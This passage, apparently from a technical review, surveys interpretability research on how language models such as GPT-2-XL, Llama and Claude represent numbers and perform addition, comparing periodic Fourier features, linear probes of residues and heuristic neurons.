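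*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication? (2025)* comes closest to confirming this view. A two-layer network trained on products in the ordinary way got about 1% of them right, and a 12-layer network did no better. Another two-layer network succeeded with implicit chain of thought, a method that starts training with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. In the successful network, waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, together with a constant, explained a median of 84% of the variation in the digit embeddings. But there are only ten digits, and these waves have five adjustable coefficients apart from the constant, so they would explain about 56% of the variation even in random vectors. The study also reports a perfect fit with the full set of waves, but a full set fits any ten values exactly.

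The ordinary networks' failure shows that splitting numbers into tokens is not enough to produce the features if the network never learns the task. Their digit-level accuracy was about 80%, so they had learned something about the products, but not how to connect digits that are far apart.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable (2026)* is a second multiplication study in which the format of the text affects the network's internal representations. It placed a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network predicted the next digit, and its vectors encoded the incoming carry as a ring. The ring represents a carry rather than a residue of an operand, so it does not confirm the argument about periods 2, 5 and 10. The result does suggest that a network builds the intermediate quantities that the written format makes useful.

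The evidence from addition fits the tokenization view less well. *Shattered Compositionality (2026)* trained small Transformers on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and found that they learned the highest digits of the answer first and the lowest last, even when they wrote the answer in reverse. The last digit is the purest modular problem in the sum because it has no incoming carry, and Fu and colleagues argue that the pressure to learn residues is clearest at the last token. If that pressure dominated from the start, we would expect the models to learn the last digit early.

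The conflict may be only one of timing, since a network can represent rough size first and form residues later, when the remaining errors are in the last digits. Adding four numbers is also harder than adding two, because the last digit of the sum depends on four digits instead of two. The study did not examine the Fourier spectrum, so it does not show whether its networks ended up with periodic features.

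### What follows for GPT-2-XL

The tokenization view explains the run from random weights well. The sums never wrapped around, and the network got most of them right without forming periodic features. The view also implies that the same architecture, starting from random weights, should form spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 if it trains on long numbers split into regular three-digit tokens, but nobody has checked this in this model. GPT-2's own tokenizer would suit this test poorly because it lacks tokens for some three-digit numbers and would split long numbers irregularly.

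Zhou and colleagues wrote in the original study's abstract that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism they found. The long-sum networks narrow that claim, because they show that periodic number embeddings can form from sums alone, without pretraining. But the claim covers the whole calculation as well as the embeddings, and Fu and colleagues did not trace how their networks add. How the fine-tuned model divides the work between attention and MLPs might therefore still depend on pretraining.

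For single-token tasks, the contrast between the two GPT-2-XL runs is still evidence that pretraining helps. The model trained from scratch on the sums did not develop a periodic code, while the pretrained model already had one and ended up more accurate. A code can be very useful for a task even if training on that task alone is unlikely to produce it. Transplanting pretrained embeddings into GPT-2-small also made the same sums much easier to learn.

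The tokenization view therefore explains why the network trained from scratch lacked the features, but not how the pretrained network learned to add. Fine-tuning could have sharpened a calculation learned in pretraining or built a new one, and the network trained from scratch would look the same in both cases. Longer numbers would make these possibilities harder to tell apart, because fine-tuning on sums that span several tokens can itself create or strengthen features that encode residues. Periodic features in a model fine-tuned on such sums count as inherited only if they were measured before fine-tuning.

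## Whether a periodic signal in the embeddings is one the model can use

Fine-tuning can reuse number features from pretraining only if the later layers can read them, whether it sharpens an old calculation or builds a new one. Much of the early evidence for such features consists of Fourier spikes in the number embeddings, but Fu and colleagues showed that a spike alone does not establish that later layers can read the feature.

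They distinguish Fourier spikes from separable residue classes, two properties that earlier work had tended to treat as one. Almost every system they examined had the spikes, but a linear probe could tell the last digits apart in only some of them.

### Power at a period and the scatter within a class

Take the vectors e(n) of N numbers and a period T that divides N. Let μᵣ be the average vector of the numbers with residue r, and let μ be the average of all N vectors. A linear probe depends on two kinds of scatter:

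S_B = (1/T) Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σₙ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, with r = n mod T

The between-class scatter S_B measures how far apart the class averages are. The within-class scatter S_W measures how widely the numbers in each class spread around their average.

Averaging over all numbers with the same residue mod T cancels every wave except those that repeat every T numbers, so the Fourier spectrum determines how far apart the averages are. The mean squared distance of the class averages from μ is exactly Φ_T/N, where Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics.

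Fu and colleagues use this to prove a theorem with two parts. If Φ_T = 0, all the class averages coincide and a linear probe can do no better than chance. But for any T, however large Φ_T is, there are embeddings with that much power on which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin. Power at period T is therefore necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient, because the spectrum doesn't capture the directions in which numbers of the same class scatter.

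The first part needs a qualification, because the proof covers only probes that rely on differences between the averages, such as logistic regression, the linear probe in their experiments. When the averages coincide and the classes are equally large, logistic regression's best weights are all zero. A boundary placed by hand can do better. For example, if three even numbers lie at −2, 1 and 1 and three odd numbers lie at 0, both averages are 0, but a boundary at 0.5 sorts five of the six correctly.

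### The plain number line

For the second part, Fu and colleagues give each number a single coordinate:

e(n) = A (n mod T) + B ⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of complete blocks of T below n. A sets the distance between residues, and B sets the distance between blocks. If T = 5, N = 25, A = 1 and B = 5, then e(n) = n, the ordinary number line from 0 to 24.

The numbers with residue 0 are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and their average is 10. The other class averages are 11, 12, 13 and 14. The mean squared distance of the five class averages from the overall average of 12 is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, so Φ₅ = 25 × 2 = 50. Within each class, the mean squared distance from the class average is 50, so the residue accounts for 2 of the 52 units of variance.

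A linear classifier on a line divides it into intervals, with at most one for each class. It does best here by giving 0, 1, 2 and 3 an interval each and assigning everything from 4 upwards to residue 4. It then correctly classifies 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 14, 19 and 24, which is 9 of the 25 numbers, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. The advantage comes only from the ends of the line and shrinks as the line gets longer. For the last digits of 0 to 999, the best possible accuracy is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

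With B = 0.1 instead of 5, the numbers with residue 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with residue 1 between 1 and 1.4, and so on. A linear classifier now classifies every number correctly, but Φ₅ is still 50 because B doesn't affect the distances between the class averages.

The number line has power at period 5 but no spike there. Its power falls smoothly from 26.9 to 18.1 to 13.3 across components 4, 5 and 6, which have periods of 6.25, 5 and 4.17. Any steadily rising list of numbers has some power at every period, so the number line shows that non-zero power is a weak condition, but not that a visible spike can mislead.

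Another choice of A and B does show that. The formula can also be written as a line plus a sawtooth:

e(n) = (B/T) n + (A − B/T)(n mod T)

The sawtooth is zero for the number line. Fu and colleagues plot an example for the numbers 0 to 999, with T = 10, A = 5 and B = 31, in which the sawtooth has a slope of 1.9 and the line has a slope of 3.1. The power at period 10 is then (AT/B)² ≈ 2.6 times that of the line alone, which produces a visible peak. The best linear classifier still predicts the last digit with only about 10.9% accuracy, because numbers with different last digits remain interleaved along the whole line.

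### An LSTM with spikes but no readable digits

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the classes lie far apart and each class is compact. The best ratio it can find is

λ = max over v of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

Φ_T only bounds this ratio, and the upper bound is (T − 1) × cond(S_W) times the lower bound, where cond(S_W) is the within-class scatter in the widest direction divided by the scatter in the narrowest. Even a strong periodic signal is hard to read if it lies in directions where embeddings within each class also scatter widely.

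Fu and colleagues found this in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained it and a Transformer of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The LSTM's number embeddings had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's, but its λ ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Probes on the LSTM performed at chance for every modulus, while those on the Transformer reached a kappa of 96% for mod 2 and 85% for mod 10.

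The networks were also trained with different optimizers, AdamW for the LSTM and Muon for this Transformer. The optimizer explains little of the gap, because a Transformer trained with AdamW still reached 72.1% for mod 10. The architecture matters more. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, lowered the LSTM's cond(S_W) from 8,569 to 1,048. With them, its kappa rose from chance to 85% for mod 2 and 39% for mod 10.

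A linear probe can also miss information that is present. The Transformer that scored 85.4% for mod 10 scored only 63.5% for mod 5, although the last digit determines the residue mod 5. Reducing the first probe's predicted digit mod 5 would give a kappa of at least 84%. The direct probe does worse because it has to put digits such as 3 and 8 into one class, and these lie at opposite points of the circle of period 10. No straight boundary can group them unless the embeddings also contain a strong enough signal of period 5. Later layers are nonlinear and could identify the digit first, then combine the classes. Chance-level scores therefore make it unlikely that the LSTM's embeddings hold usable digits, but they don't rule it out.

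Spikes in the Fourier spectrum appear even without a network. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number token occurs in the training text and used that count as a one-dimensional embedding. The spectrum of the counts also had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but probes on the counts did no better than chance.

The likely cause is that people prefer round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. Small numbers were more frequent than large ones, and round numbers more frequent than others of similar size. People round 99 up to 100, estimate crowds in hundreds and celebrate anniversaries in multiples of five.

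This habit alone can produce all the familiar periods. If every multiple of ten occurs more often by the same amount, the Fourier transform of the counts has equal peaks at frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and so on, which include the periods 10, 5 and 2. But such counts only separate round numbers from the rest, so a model can't use them to tell 41 from 47. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the token counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings contain little more than how often each number occurs.

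### What separable classes require from the training text

To find out where the readable form comes from, Fu and colleagues kept the Transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and altered the training. Some versions limited which tokens the network could connect, and others replaced the numbers in the text. All of them produced nearly the same Fourier spikes, but the probes gave very different results:

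| Training condition | What the network loses | Kappa, mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Nothing | 85.4% |
| At most 8 number tokens per segment | Some links between number tokens | 77.2% |
| At most 2 number tokens per segment | Most links between number tokens | 53.0% |
| 1 number token per segment | All links between number tokens | 45.0% |
| Context of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0% |
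| Context of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 51.7% |
| Context of 2 tokens | All but the preceding token | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | Links between numbers and their text | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled | All that distinguishes one number from another, except frequency | Chance |

In the swapped version, each document's numbers were replaced with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, kept in their original order. A network could still learn which numbers tend to follow one another, but not which words go with which numbers. In the resampled version, every number token was drawn independently at random according to the overall number frequencies.

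A network trained without any two number tokens appearing together still reached 45.0%, so words alone carry a good deal of information about last digits. English ordinal endings are one possible cue, since "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, and "nd" follows 22, 32 and 42. Nobody has shown that the network learns from these endings, but they would be visible even in a context of two tokens.

Links between number tokens account for the rest. These include links within a single number as well as between separate numbers, because a limit of one number token per segment also separates the parts of any long number that the tokenizer has split. The fall from 85.4% to 45.0% could come partly from losing the links within numbers.

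A mathematical theory of word embeddings suggests how such patterns in text become circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied models that learn only from how often words occur near each other. These models approximate a table whose entry for words i and j is roughly

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

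P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. If the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row above, and the table's main directions of variation are sine and cosine waves. These waves come in pairs of equal strength, and each pair traces a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

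The strength of each wave depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance. If co-occurrence just falls off with distance, the slow waves are stronger than the fast ones and no period stands out. For period 10 to stand out, numbers that are 10, 20 or 30 apart would have to occur together unusually often or share surrounding words. Karkada and colleagues tested calendar months, historical years and places, but not last digits, so applying their results to residues is an extrapolation. Round numbers probably violate the assumption of symmetry, since writers have more reason to mention 20 and 30 together than 23 and 33.

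Even so, the theory accounts for two of the results in the table. Resampling keeps number tokens in their original places but picks each number at random. Each word or number then has the same entry in M for every number, so M contains no information about residues. Classes can also remain separable without direct links between numbers. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle of months remained at moderate embedding sizes, because many other words vary with the season and the months get their order from those words.

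### How GPT-2 scores on the same test

The pretrained models behind the fine-tuning dispute have separable classes as well as spikes. Fu and colleagues ran their linear probe on every number below 1,000 that has its own token, which gives 819 numbers for the two GPT-2 models and 1,000 for the other two models here:

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 4 | Mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
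| GPT-2-small | 99.4% | −3.5% | 64.5% | 98.5% | −9.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-2-XL | 99.8% | −10.4% | 77.6% | 98.4% | −12.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 82.0% | 100.0% | −10.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

These scores come from numbers the probe had not seen. This matters because GPT-2-XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions, so a linear classifier could almost certainly fit any labelling of 819 vectors, even a random one. Fu and colleagues divided the numbers into ten parts, tested on each part in turn and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. The probe's failure on mod 7 confirms that the method does not find residues for every modulus.

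The embeddings also encode more than the last digit. The residue mod 4 depends on the last two digits, and a probe using only parity would have a kappa of 33%, while GPT-2-XL reaches 77.6%. Residues mod 7 are largely readable in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so the absence of that period from GPT-2 does not reflect a general limit on what models can learn from text.

Zhou and colleagues inferred from the spectrum of GPT-2-XL's embeddings that they contained usable features. The inference was unreliable, but its conclusion holds for this model. GPT-2-small's score matters for the transplant experiment, in which a network with randomly initialized layers learned perfect addition using GPT-2-small's frozen embeddings. The probe could read last digits from those embeddings, but this does not show that the network relied on that information. For fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the evidence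 of use comes from the frequency filters.

The probes also worked on numbers that take several tokens. Fu and colleagues tested numbers up to 999,999, probing the vector at the last token in a middle layer. A high score for mod 10 is weak evidence that the model combines tokens, because the last token already contains the last digit. Mod 1000 is a harder test because it requires information from an earlier token whenever the last token has fewer than three digits. The mod 1000 probe on GPT-2-XL still reached 99.0%. The model's layers therefore already combine the parts of a written number before any training on sums, though this is different from adding two numbers.

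### Reading exact values and separate digits

A probe for n mod 10 tests only one property of a number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested whether an embedding identifies its exact number. Each number has only one embedding, so the probe had to recognise numbers it had not seen in training, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. Their probe compares the embedding with a list of sine and cosine values for each candidate from 0 to 999 and selects the best match.

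A probe built from sine waves recovered the exact number from the embeddings with near-perfect accuracy in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. Probes based on a straight line or a binary code were less accurate. The sine-wave probe's accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so the sine waves alone did not produce the result. GPT-2 was not tested.

OLMo 2 32B is the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of sums wrong, so accurate addition does not require periodic embeddings. The model's later layers may construct periodic features that its embeddings lack, or it may add in some other way.

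Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether imprecise embeddings cause errors. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern of the others and changed nothing else. On sums involving these numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The adjustment could not improve addition much overall, because only 4.6% of the model's addition errors involved a misread number. Most of the other errors must arise later, in the calculation or the output. If GPT-2-XL resembles this model, more precise embeddings would account for only a small part of what fine-tuning achieves.

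Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with the earlier one, published a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They found that a similar probe could usually recover exact numbers from the middle layers too, in ordinary sentences as well as in exercises. They also reported that all the models share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, so the agreement is less striking than it sounds. They left out models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, for lack of hardware.

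When a model was about to give a wrong product or quotient, Štefánik and colleagues moved its internal vector towards one that their probe decodes as the right answer. At the best layers and settings, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The experiment shows that the later layers can use an answer in this form, but not that cleaner waves help a model to calculate, because the researchers supplied the right answer themselves.

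The Clock algorithm needs the residues to lie in order around a circle. The success of an ordinary linear probe does not establish this order, because the probe would also succeed if the ten digits lay in separable but unordered clusters. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested the circular order directly. For each digit position, they trained a linear map from a model's internal vector to a point on a circle, with the ten digits equally spaced.

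From layer 3 on, the maps recovered all the digits of unseen numbers up to 2,000 with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral, unlike Llama, gives every digit its own token, so the result does not depend on one tokenizer. In most other bases accuracy stayed below about 20%, though it was higher in base 5. A single circle with 2,000 positions identified fewer than 1% of the numbers.

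Levy and Geva conclude, partly from behavioural evidence, that the models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. When Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared only the sizes of the numbers should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ.

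The probe results are also compatible with the number helix. On a circle of period 100, the numbers 20 to 29 cover the angles from 72° to 104.4°. If the map turns the circle back by 16.2°, each of these numbers lies within 16.2° of the correct position for the digit 2, and the boundary with the next digit is 18° from that position. A precise wave of period 100 would therefore be enough to read the tens digit, though with a margin of only 1.8°. Separate digit circles would tolerate more noise. The two descriptions agree on the units digit, because its digit circle is the circle of period 10.

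To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "x + 0 =" and reversed one digit's circle at layer 3, which should change that digit by 5. For 375, reversing the tens digit should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens. About half of the answers were at least close. A similar edit based on a straight-line code succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

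The circles therefore have some influence on the output, but most edits did not produce the intended answer. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They acknowledge that the model may also hold the number in other forms. Adding zero only requires the model to copy x, so the test gives little evidence about how it would combine two operands.

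### Fine-tuning with and without readable residues

If separable residues help a model learn arithmetic, a model that has them should learn to add faster than one that has only the spikes. Fu and colleagues compared two such Transformers, which they had pretrained themselves, one on the original text and one on the text with resampled numbers. They fine-tuned both on 6-digit and on 9-digit addition and measured loss and accuracy on 5,000 evaluation sums. Their learning curves show that the model pretrained on the original text learned markedly faster on both tasks, but they do not quantify the speed-up.

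The spikes cannot account for the difference, since both models began with nearly the same ones. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning uses separable residues, but resampling destroys much more than residues. Pretraining on random numbers does not teach a model that 480 is larger than 48, that 1999 is probably a year or how the tokens of a long number fit together. Any of this knowledge could speed up learning. Such pretraining also does not train the later layers to distinguish one number from another, because knowing which number appeared did not help predict the rest of the text.

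Networks can develop separable residues from training on multi-token addition alone, so the model with resampled numbers could build the missing features during fine-tuning. Its slower start may partly reflect the time this takes.

A narrower experiment would start from the model trained on the original text and remove only the residues. The theorem supplies the recipe, which is to subtract from each number's vector the difference between its class average and the overall average:

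e′(n) = e(n) − (μᵣ − μ), with r = n mod 10

All ten class averages then coincide and Φ₁₀ is zero, but the within-class scatter, which includes most of the information about size, is unchanged. Fine-tuning the edited and unedited models on single-token sums would show how much the residues in the embeddings contribute. But the edit might also slow learning because the pretrained layers receive unfamiliar inputs. To control for that, a third model could have the same amount of power removed at periods unrelated to the last digit.

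## Whether the pretrained calculation is one algorithm or many rules of thumb

The claim that fine-tuning sharpens an algorithm assumes that the pretrained model has one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no fine-tuning on arithmetic, and concluded that these models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to only some problems. By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported finding the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a slightly later version of Llama 3 8B.

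Here, an algorithm means a procedure that applies the same few steps to every pair of numbers, as column addition does. A model could instead memorise a separate answer for every pair. Nikankin and colleagues place language models between the two, arguing that they memorise rules, such as one that favours results between 150 and 180 for suitable operands. Each rule applies to many problems, but the model must combine rules to reach an answer.

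### Sorting neurons by what activates them

Nikankin and colleagues tested all four arithmetic operations with bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", mostly on numbers from 0 to 300. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, where the later MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, six heads are enough for addition, and a linear probe can decode the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

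Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands and used the logit lens to see which numbers' scores its output vector raises. Some neurons respond to a combination of the operands and directly raise the scores of matching answers, while others respond to one operand and write information that later layers can use.

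They identified several types of rule from these plots. A neuron may respond when an operand or the result lies in a certain range, has a certain residue, or matches a digit pattern such as a 6 in the tens place. It may also respond when the two operands are equal. Some division neurons favour a small set of unrelated results.

To match neurons to rules automatically, they counted the prompts to which a rule applies, say k of them, and took the k prompts for which the neuron is most active. The score is

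score = (number of those k prompts that satisfy the rule) / k

For neurons that favour answers directly, the classification procedure first weights the activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer. A neuron counts as implementing a rule if its score for that rule is at least 0.6, so it can match several rules. In Llama 3 8B, the procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

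That threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. By chance, a neuron unrelated to a rule would score about the share of prompts the rule covers, which is 8% for one residue mod 13 but 50% for parity. A score of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence of tuning to a residue mod 13 but shows only a mild preference for even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by inspecting false matches and misses, and they acknowledge that their rule types reflect what people find easy to recognise. The 91% therefore shows that most of the important neurons have a recognisable tuning, but not that each carries out its rule cleanly.

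### One sum as a vote

The study lists four randomly chosen addition neurons from Llama 3 8B, and the sum 42 + 222 = 264 fits a rule of each:

- A neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands, including first operands from 0 to 50.
- A neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that are 2 mod 5.
- One neuron in layer 31 responds to sums from 240 to 270, and its output vector most favours the numbers from 250 to 259.
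- Another neuron in layer 31 responds to sums ending in 64. Its output vector favours numbers ending in 63 or 64, such as 164, 263 and 363.

The two earlier neurons do not favour the answer itself. Suppose a later neuron uses the operands' residues, 2 and 2, to favour sums that are 4 mod 5, and each of the three rules about the result adds one point to every number that satisfies it.

| Candidate | From 240 to 270 | Ends in 63 or 64 | 4 mod 5 | Points |
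|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 263 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 269 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 364 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No other number gets three points. In the real network, the votes are unequal because the size of each neuron's vote depends on how active the neuron is and how strongly its output vector promotes the candidate.

Losing one rule leaves the correct answer tied with a few other candidates. Without the residue rule, 263 ties with 264. Without the range rule, every number ending in 64 ties, so errors would be multiples of 100. Without the digit rule, six candidates tie, from 244 to 269.

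The ablation results are consistent with the model using many rules of thumb. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that matched one rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In a second test, they switched off neurons whose rules applied to each individual problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

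In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support. This small difference suggests that the model fails because its rules respond unreliably or carry too little weight, rather than because it lacks rules for those problems.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude

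Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths that meet at the end. Researchers traced these paths by training a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers with only a few units active at a time. Each unit responds to some property of the text, such as a number ending in 6, and the researchers followed how the units influence one another.

Along one path, units for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a unit for sums near 92. Along the other, units for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a unit for that pair of digits, which activates units for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

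When the researchers reversed the activity of the units for the final 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Reversing the units for the final 9 gave 91, but the same pattern would have given 92, the last digit of 6 + 6 being 2, so the replacement digit follows no simple rule. The size path stayed mostly intact when they disturbed the last digit. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar separation in fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, where one frequency filter could spoil the size of the answer and another could spoil its last digit.

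The unit for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. It helps Claude predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with a unit for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A rule of thumb that covers only specific digits can therefore still apply in many different contexts.

The paths traced in Claude may not come from pretraining alone, because Anthropic trained the model well beyond that stage. The tracing method also favours descriptions with few active units, so it could describe one smooth rotation as many separate rules.

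Still, there is a mathematical reason to expect rule-like pieces in networks with plain MLPs, such as GPT-J. When attention has brought both operands to the last token, their contributions to a neuron's input simply add. Leaving normalisation aside, the input has the form

z(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

from which it follows that

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

Suppose the neuron is active whenever z is positive, and z is the sum of a separate contribution from each operand. If the neuron responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its two z values have a positive total. The z values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must be positive too. The neuron therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No neuron with this kind of input can respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and to nothing else. The network first needs neurons tuned to particular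 combinations of operands, and it can then build the sum from their outputs.

The Clock algorithm faces the same restriction, because cos(a + b) cannot be written as one function of a plus another function of b. Whatever method GPT-J uses to build the helix of the sum, the calculation has to pass through neurons with partial tuning, which may look like rules of thumb when examined one by one.

### A residue rule written as waves

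The rule "the sum is 4 mod 5" can be written as a function of the sum s that equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 otherwise:

r(s) = 1/5 + (2/5) cos(2π(s − 4)/5) + (2/5) cos(4π(s − 4)/5)

At s = 264 both cosines are 1, and r is 1. At s = 263 they are 0.31 and −0.81, and r is 0. The two waves have periods 5 and 2.5, and GPT-2-XL's spectrum has spikes at both. A range rule consists mainly of slow waves. For the range from 240 to 270, waves with periods longer than 31 account for about nine tenths of the variation. A model that used only range and residue rules would therefore show both the slow waves and the fast spikes that Zhou and colleagues observed, so we cannot tell from those spectra whether a model uses rules or rotations.

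A neuron can also turn a periodic feature into a rule of thumb. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 4)/5) − 0.5, where s is the sum, and the neuron is active only when its input is positive. The neuron is then active only when s is 4 mod 5, because the cosine is 1 for those sums and at most 0.31 for all others.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted neuron inputs in GPT-J with a formula of this kind:

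N(a, b) = Σₜ cₜ t + Σₜ Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)

Here t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The constants c set the strength of each term, and the constants d set where each wave peaks. This formula describes a neuron before its nonlinearity, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted neurons after the nonlinearity and considered their effect on the answer. So the same neuron could easily appear as a wave in one study and as a residue rule in the other.

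Some rules are harder to express with the formula. A neuron that responds to equal operands depends on a − b, and the formula has no term for that difference. Claude has units for sums of any length that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and no wave with a fixed period describes these units. The fitted formulas preserved most but not all of GPT-J's performance, so GPT-J may also use other rules.

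### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence that a single mechanism handles many kinds of question. They gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums as well as questions whose answers were months, weekdays or times of day. When the amount to add was at most one cycle, the model was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

To find where the calculation happens, they used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of the residual stream carrying a given piece of information. It learns a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, then replaces the vector h from one prompt with

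h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h′ comes from another prompt. This transfers only the part of h′ that lies in the directions of R. Training adjusts R until the transfer changes the answer as expected. For example, transferring October from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

Feucht and colleagues could transfer either input of a calendar question with more than 95% success just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while transfers of the answer worked almost perfectly. They trained the search separately for each task, and it identified layer 18 at the last token every time.

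The next experiments moved answer information between tasks. Moving it from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model say February, the month that corresponds to 14. Such transfers produced the expected month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the other direction, moving answer information from a month question into a sum produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Month questions with the same answer still produced different numbers if their underlying sums differed. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March.

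Llama sometimes adds correctly but still gets the answer wrong because it fails to convert the total into a month. It fails on some questions, such as "twenty months after October", but in 63% of transfers from failed questions into sums, it produced the correct number, which is 30 in this example. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, warn that a model can perform poorly even when it has a sound procedure, because other signals can drown out that procedure's contribution. This caution also applies to GPT-2-XL before fine-tuning.

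The tasks share neurons too. The search for neurons that write to the relevant directions in layer 18 found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays, 26 for hours and 28 for plain addition. All the neurons for the calendar tasks, except one for hours, are among the 28 for addition. Llama evidently did not learn a separate set of rules for each kind of question.

Yet several of the 28 look like separate heuristics. On questions about hours, one multiplies a signal for starting times that are multiples of 5 by a signal for numbers of hours added that are 1 mod 5, so it responds to six hours after 15:00, for example. Another responds only when both inputs are even, so it doesn't respond to two odd numbers, even though their sum is also even.

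The neurons for each period jointly produce an angle, so the group can fairly be described as performing a rotation even if a rule fairly describes a single neuron. The neurons cannot form a simple lookup table. A full table for residues mod 5 would need 25 entries, one for each pair of residues, but at most 22 of the 28 neurons could have period 5, because two handle parity and the other four periods need at least one each.

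Periodic features may not be the whole mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to make the components along these features' directions ten times as strong as usual to steer Llama's answers, and they suggest that the features alone may not fully override later computation. They also studied only addition, not questions such as "four months before July". Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, so a circuit that serves many kinds of addition may contribute much less to subtraction or multiplication.

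### Where the accounts still differ

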